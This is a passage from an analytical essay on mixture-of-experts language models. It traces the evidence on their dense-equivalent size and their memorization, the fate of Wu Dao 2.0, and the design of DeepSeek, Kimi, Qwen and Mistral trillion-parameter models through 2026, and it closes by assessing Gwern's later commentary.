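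*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tests how well a simple classifier can tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's internal activity. Two MoE models in the study have dense relatives, and both performed like dense models closer in size to their total parameter count than to their active count. That places them above the geometric mean of the two counts, but two models on one unusual task are weak evidence.

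The rule is a reasonable first guess, with an error of perhaps a factor of three either way. Hardly any evidence supports it at 671 billion parameters, where a controlled test would require a dense model of well over 100 billion parameters trained on the same data.

### Memorization and reasoning

Testing Gwern's suspicion that MoE favours memorization over abstraction requires comparing MoE and dense models with the same loss. Fedus and colleagues did this by plotting benchmark scores against loss. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, Switch models scored higher than dense models with the same loss. On SuperGLUE, which they treated as a test of reasoning, the largest Switch models often scored lower. They had only a few models and said they would need more to confirm the pattern.

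Their other results are less clear-cut. Switch-XXL raised the best score on ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 49.4 to 65.7. Among smaller models at equal computation, Switch-Base beat T5-Base by 6.7 points on WinoGrande and 6.2 on TriviaQA, but lost by 2.7 on the harder of two sets of school science questions. So experts often helped with reasoning too at equal computation.

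GLaM's results show a similar mixture. With one example in the prompt, it scored 75.8 on TriviaQA, well above GPT-3's 68.0, which Du and colleagues took as a sign that the extra parameters store knowledge. But it also beat GPT-3 on average in six of seven task categories, including common-sense reasoning and inference between sentences.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi et al., 2024) concludes that "experts improve memorization more than reasoning". This agrees with the Switch results, and one would expect it from a design that adds storage but hardly any computation.

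The best evidence on learning from examples comes from Artetxe and colleagues, who tested their models on three tasks, both without examples and with 50 to 100 examples in the prompt, or as many as would fit. Three of the MoE models have almost the same zero-shot average on these tasks as one of the dense models, so we can compare how much the examples helped each, although the paper doesn't present its results this way.

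| Dense model | MoE model | Zero-shot accuracy (dense, MoE) | Gain from examples, dense | Gain from examples, MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 61.4, 61.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 207 billion | 63.1, 63.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 13 billion | 1,100 billion | 68.0, 67.8 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

The dense model gained more each time, by between 1.1 and 1.6 points, which is consistent with Gwern's suggestion about meta-learning. The effect is small and rests on three tasks and one early MoE design. When both had examples, the largest MoE model still beat the dense model of similar computation, by 70.1 to 69.3.

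## What became of the trillion-parameter models, from Wu Dao 2.0 to today's?

### Wu Dao 2.0 and its successors

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute set up with government money, presented Wu Dao 2.0 at its annual conference on 1 June 2021 and called it the largest model in the world. Chen Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported demonstrations in which Wu Dao wrote poems in classical Chinese styles, answered questions and turned descriptions into pictures. BAAI also announced several benchmark records, but smaller "sub-models" had set them. One of these sub-models was CogView, which BAAI said generated better images than OpenAI's DALL-E.

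Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, reviewed 26 large Chinese models. They found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of models, and that no paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters. The models in the series that did have papers were far smaller. CogView had 4 billion parameters, and the language model CPM-2 had 11 billion in its dense version and 198 billion in its MoE version. We therefore can't tell from the published record whether the 1.75-trillion-parameter model was any good.

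We have little but hearsay on that question. In the LessWrong thread about the announcement, one commenter had heard that Wu Dao scored well below GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. The commenter gave no number or source, and another reader wondered whether scores in different languages were comparable. A model trained largely on Chinese could easily do badly on an English test. The rumour fits Gwern's view of MoE models but is too weak to support it.

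Wu Dao 2.0's developers later made clear that its parameter count was not comparable with GPT-3's. In 2022, Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) described it as a sparse model, made by extending a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts. These figures are consistent with the model's total parameter count if about 3.6 billion of the 4.8 billion parameters were in feed-forward layers and KEG replaced each of those layers with 480 experts of the same size. KEG did not specify how many experts ran on each token. If only one did, Wu Dao had about 4.8 billion active parameters and did roughly 3% of GPT-3's arithmetic per token.

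The group returned to a dense design for its next model, GLM-130B. It planned the model in December 2021 and trained it from May to July 2022 on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. The group wanted an accurate model that anyone could download, and chose 130 billion parameters so that it would run on a single server with eight GPUs. GLM-130B scored 80.2% on LAMBADA, against 76.2% for GPT-3. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, it scored 44.8%, 0.9 points above GPT-3.

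In the same document, the group, which had built one of the largest MoE models in the world, wrote that MoE models "do not perform as well as dense models of the same scale". This is Gwern's main point. The group still hoped to extend GLM-130B to trillions of parameters by adding experts.

Alibaba's M6-10T reached 10 trillion parameters in October 2021. Ding and Xiao put its training compute at 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or ten days on 512 GPUs, less than a fiftieth of what GPT-3 used. BaGuaLu, from April 2022, is the 174-trillion-parameter model that Gwern took for a technical demonstration. Ding and Xiao write at one point that researchers trained a model of that size, but their table supports Gwern's reading, since it lists 14.5 trillion parameters and adds that the system was "able to train up to 174T". Ding and Xiao nevertheless cited BaGuaLu in April 2023 as one of the signs that Chinese models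 were not far behind Western ones, because they took parameter count as a "rough proxy for performance".

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Twenty months later, in December 2024, the Chinese MoE model DeepSeek-V3 caught up with Llama 3.1 405B, the best dense model whose weights were public, which Meta had released in July. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Llama on 15.6 trillion. At six FLOPs per active parameter per token, training works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama, more than eleven times as much.

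DeepSeek compared the two before any fine-tuning, along with Qwen2.5 72B, a smaller dense model from Alibaba:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (MoE, 37 billion active) | Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | Qwen2.5 72B (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 87.1 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 82.9 | 82.7 | 71.9 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous words) | 84.9 | 85.2 | 82.3 |

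The comparison with Llama probably overstates DeepSeek-V3's dense equivalent. Taken at face value, it implies at least 400 billion parameters, more than twice what the geometric-mean rule gives. Qwen2.5, a dense model with less than a fifth of Llama's parameters, also beat Llama on MMLU and MATH, so Llama was evidently easy to beat on those tests for a model of its size. DeepSeek had also increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which must account for some of the large lead on MATH.

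The TriviaQA scores are more favourable to the architecture. Qwen2.5 has nearly twice as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but scores far lower, whereas Llama, with 405 billion parameters, matches DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's idle experts seem to store a good deal of knowledge, as we would expect from the experiments on memorization.

### The largest models of 2025 and 2026

The open models then passed a trillion parameters again. In the table, a dash means that the developer's announcement gives no figure.

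| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 15.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | over 32 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | — |
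| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | — |

The Chinese startup Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported the best results among open models that answer without extended reasoning first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the largest open model at its release, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. It has about the same total parameter count as Switch-C, but DeepSeek puts its active parameters at 49 billion, about 29 times as many as Switch-C's.

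Moonshot's K3 came close to the best closed models. Kimi (2026) reported that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models tested. Alibaba's Qwen team published similar results for Qwen3.8-Max. The model scored 92.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, equalling Fable 5. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, it scored 67.7, ahead of GPT 5.6 Sol's 64.6 but well short of Fable 5's 80.0. The developers ran these tests themselves, and several of the others in Qwen's list are in-house benchmarks.

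By November 2026 the largest open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further trained version of K3 (People's Daily Online, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026). It ranked first among open models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on how well they handle real users' tasks (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). This is better evidence than a developer's own table of results, because Moonshot did not choose the tasks.

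The design has also spread outside China. The French company Mistral built a model with a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, in roughly two months on 4,000 GPUs, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

Much less is known about the closed models. GPT-4 has been rumored since 2023 to be an MoE model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has never confirmed this. Google has said that Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 are MoE models but hasn't given their sizes. We therefore can't tell whether the closed models that beat K3 have more total or active parameters.

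### What changed in the design

Qwen3.8 illustrates most of the changes since Switch. It has 92 layers, each with 512 experts, and the router picks ten of them for each token. A shared expert runs as well, whatever the router chooses. The vectors have 8,192 entries and each expert is 2,048 wide. Experts now usually consist of three matrices where Switch had two, so we can repeat the calculation for Switch-C with the new dimensions:

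- One expert: 3 × 8,192 × 2,048 ≈ 50 million parameters
- All 513 experts in 92 layers: ≈ 2.4 trillion
- The 11 that run, in 92 layers: ≈ 51 billion

The second figure matches the published total. The remaining 44 billion active parameters are in the attention layers and other parts that process every token.

Qwen3.8's experts are small. Eleven of them together have about as many parameters as one feed-forward layer in a dense model of the same width. In Switch-C, a single expert was three quarters the size of such a layer. Krajewski and colleagues tested the fine-grained design that Qwen3.8 uses. Switch-C's router could pick one of 2,048 experts, while Qwen3.8's can choose from about 3 × 10²⁰ sets of ten. Most of those sets will never occur, but a token about French tax law no longer needs a single expert that is good at both French and tax.

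The shared expert runs on every token, which reduces a different kind of waste: duplication among the routed experts. Every token needs some of the same processing, such as basic grammar. Without a shared expert, many of the routed experts would have to learn it separately, which would leave them less room to specialize.

Load balancing has also improved. The penalty that Google's teams used in 2021 kept experts busy but pushed the router away from the choices that would have predicted the text best. *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report*, a summary of DeepSeek's work, credits DeepSeek-V3 with a way to balance experts without that penalty. DeepSeek-V3 adds an adjustable number bᵢ to each expert's score sᵢ and runs the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each training step, it lowers bᵢ slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones. This adjustment affects only which experts run,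 because the weights on their outputs still depend only on sᵢ. DeepSeek-V3 kept a very small penalty as a safeguard and no longer skipped any tokens. In K3, Moonshot went further and calculated the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores.

The increase in training data per expert may matter as much as any of this. In Meta's 2021 experiment, the models trained on 300 billion tokens and sent each token to two of 512 experts, so an average expert was trained on about 1.2 billion. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 routed experts, and an average expert was trained on about 460 billion tokens, nearly 400 times as many. If the early MoE models suffered because their experts were trained on too little text, that problem has largely gone.

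Adding experts is still a way to raise a model's total parameter count, as it was in 2021. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an unofficial technical summary, attributes the whole increase from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters to more and wider experts, with 384 per layer instead of 256. The total grew by a factor of 2.4, but the active count grew by a factor of only 1.3. Treating the total as a measure of progress therefore still overestimates it, though by much less than with Switch-C.

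### How much of the improvement is due to MoE?

K3 uses about 208 billion FLOPs per token, some 40% less than GPT-3, and is vastly more capable. Dense models have also improved enormously, so this shouldn't be credited to K3's experts. Qwen2.5 72B, with less than half of GPT-3's parameters, scored 85.0 on MMLU, compared with about 44 for GPT-3. Most of that gain must come from more and better text and from better training methods, which have helped MoE models too.

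Reinforcement learning makes the comparison even harder. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is DeepSeek-V3 trained further with a great deal of reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 solved 39.2% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while R1 solved 79.8% with the same experts and the same number of parameters.

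K3.1 Pro is a more recent example. Kimi describes it as K3 with much more computation spent on training after the initial stage, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of domains. On Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2. On Agent Arena, K3 was 0.9% better than the average model and K3.1 Pro was 5.1% better. Moonshot kept the total and active parameter counts the same but replaced some of the attention layers with a kind that needs less computation, so the extra training may not account for all of the improvement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral Large 4 also got better at coding and cyber defence after three more weeks of training.

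Moonshot estimates that K3's "scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times that of K2. It credits the gain jointly to new attention layers, sparser experts, and better data and training recipes, so the experts' share is unclear.

We can credit MoE mainly with saving computation. A dense model with as many parameters as K3 would need 27 times as much computation per token, and nobody has trained one. The controlled experiments suggest that MoE models get several times more out of a given amount of computation than dense ones, which is a big advantage when a training run costs many millions of dollars. But the improvement from Wu Dao 2.0 to K3 is much larger than this advantage alone would explain.

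### Gwern's later notes

In 2025, Gwern added bracketed comments to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. The essay had predicted that by 2024 we would have a better idea of how much of the Chinese MoE research had been nonsense, and Gwern's answer was "much of it".

This is fair to the giant models, since Wu Dao's largest model has no clear paper and BaGuaLu was mainly a supercomputing achievement. But it is less fair to the research as a whole. BAAI's team released FastMoE, software that let people train MoE models on ordinary GPUs without Google's special chips, and Alibaba, which had built M6-10T, later built Qwen3.8. Some of the experience from those years was probably useful, but it is hard to say how much.

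In 2022, Gwern had also doubted that routing tokens to separate sub-models was the right approach, and now added, "It was not". According to the new note, the trend had been towards "soft" MoE models that activate many small experts alongside dense "cores". As a result, the best models of 2025 were "scarcely recognizable as having anything to do with" those of 2021.

Gwern is right about the many small experts, but "soft" is misleading. In a fully soft design, every expert would contribute to every token in proportion to its weight. Qwen3.8 runs ten of its 512 routed experts for each token and the other 502 contribute nothing, which is the kind of hard choice Gwern had objected to. K3 is similar, with 16 of 896. Blending ten experts is softer than using one, as Switch does, but routers still select experts much as they did in 2021.

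The note also mentions experts as small as a single neuron. Researchers have tried these, but Qwen3.8's experts have 2,048 neurons each, and DeepSeek widened its experts between V3 and V4.

The dense core is not entirely new either. About half of Qwen3.8's active parameters run on every token, as did about half of Switch-C's, mostly in the attention layers. The shared expert is new, but it holds only about 5% of Qwen3.8's active parameters.

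The share of parameters used on each token has changed more than the mechanism. Switch-C used about 0.1% of its parameters per token, or 1.7 billion, while Qwen3.8 uses 4%, or 95 billion. Someone who knew only the Switch paper could easily follow what happens in a Qwen3.8 layer, which still has the "firewall" between experts that Gwern complained about.
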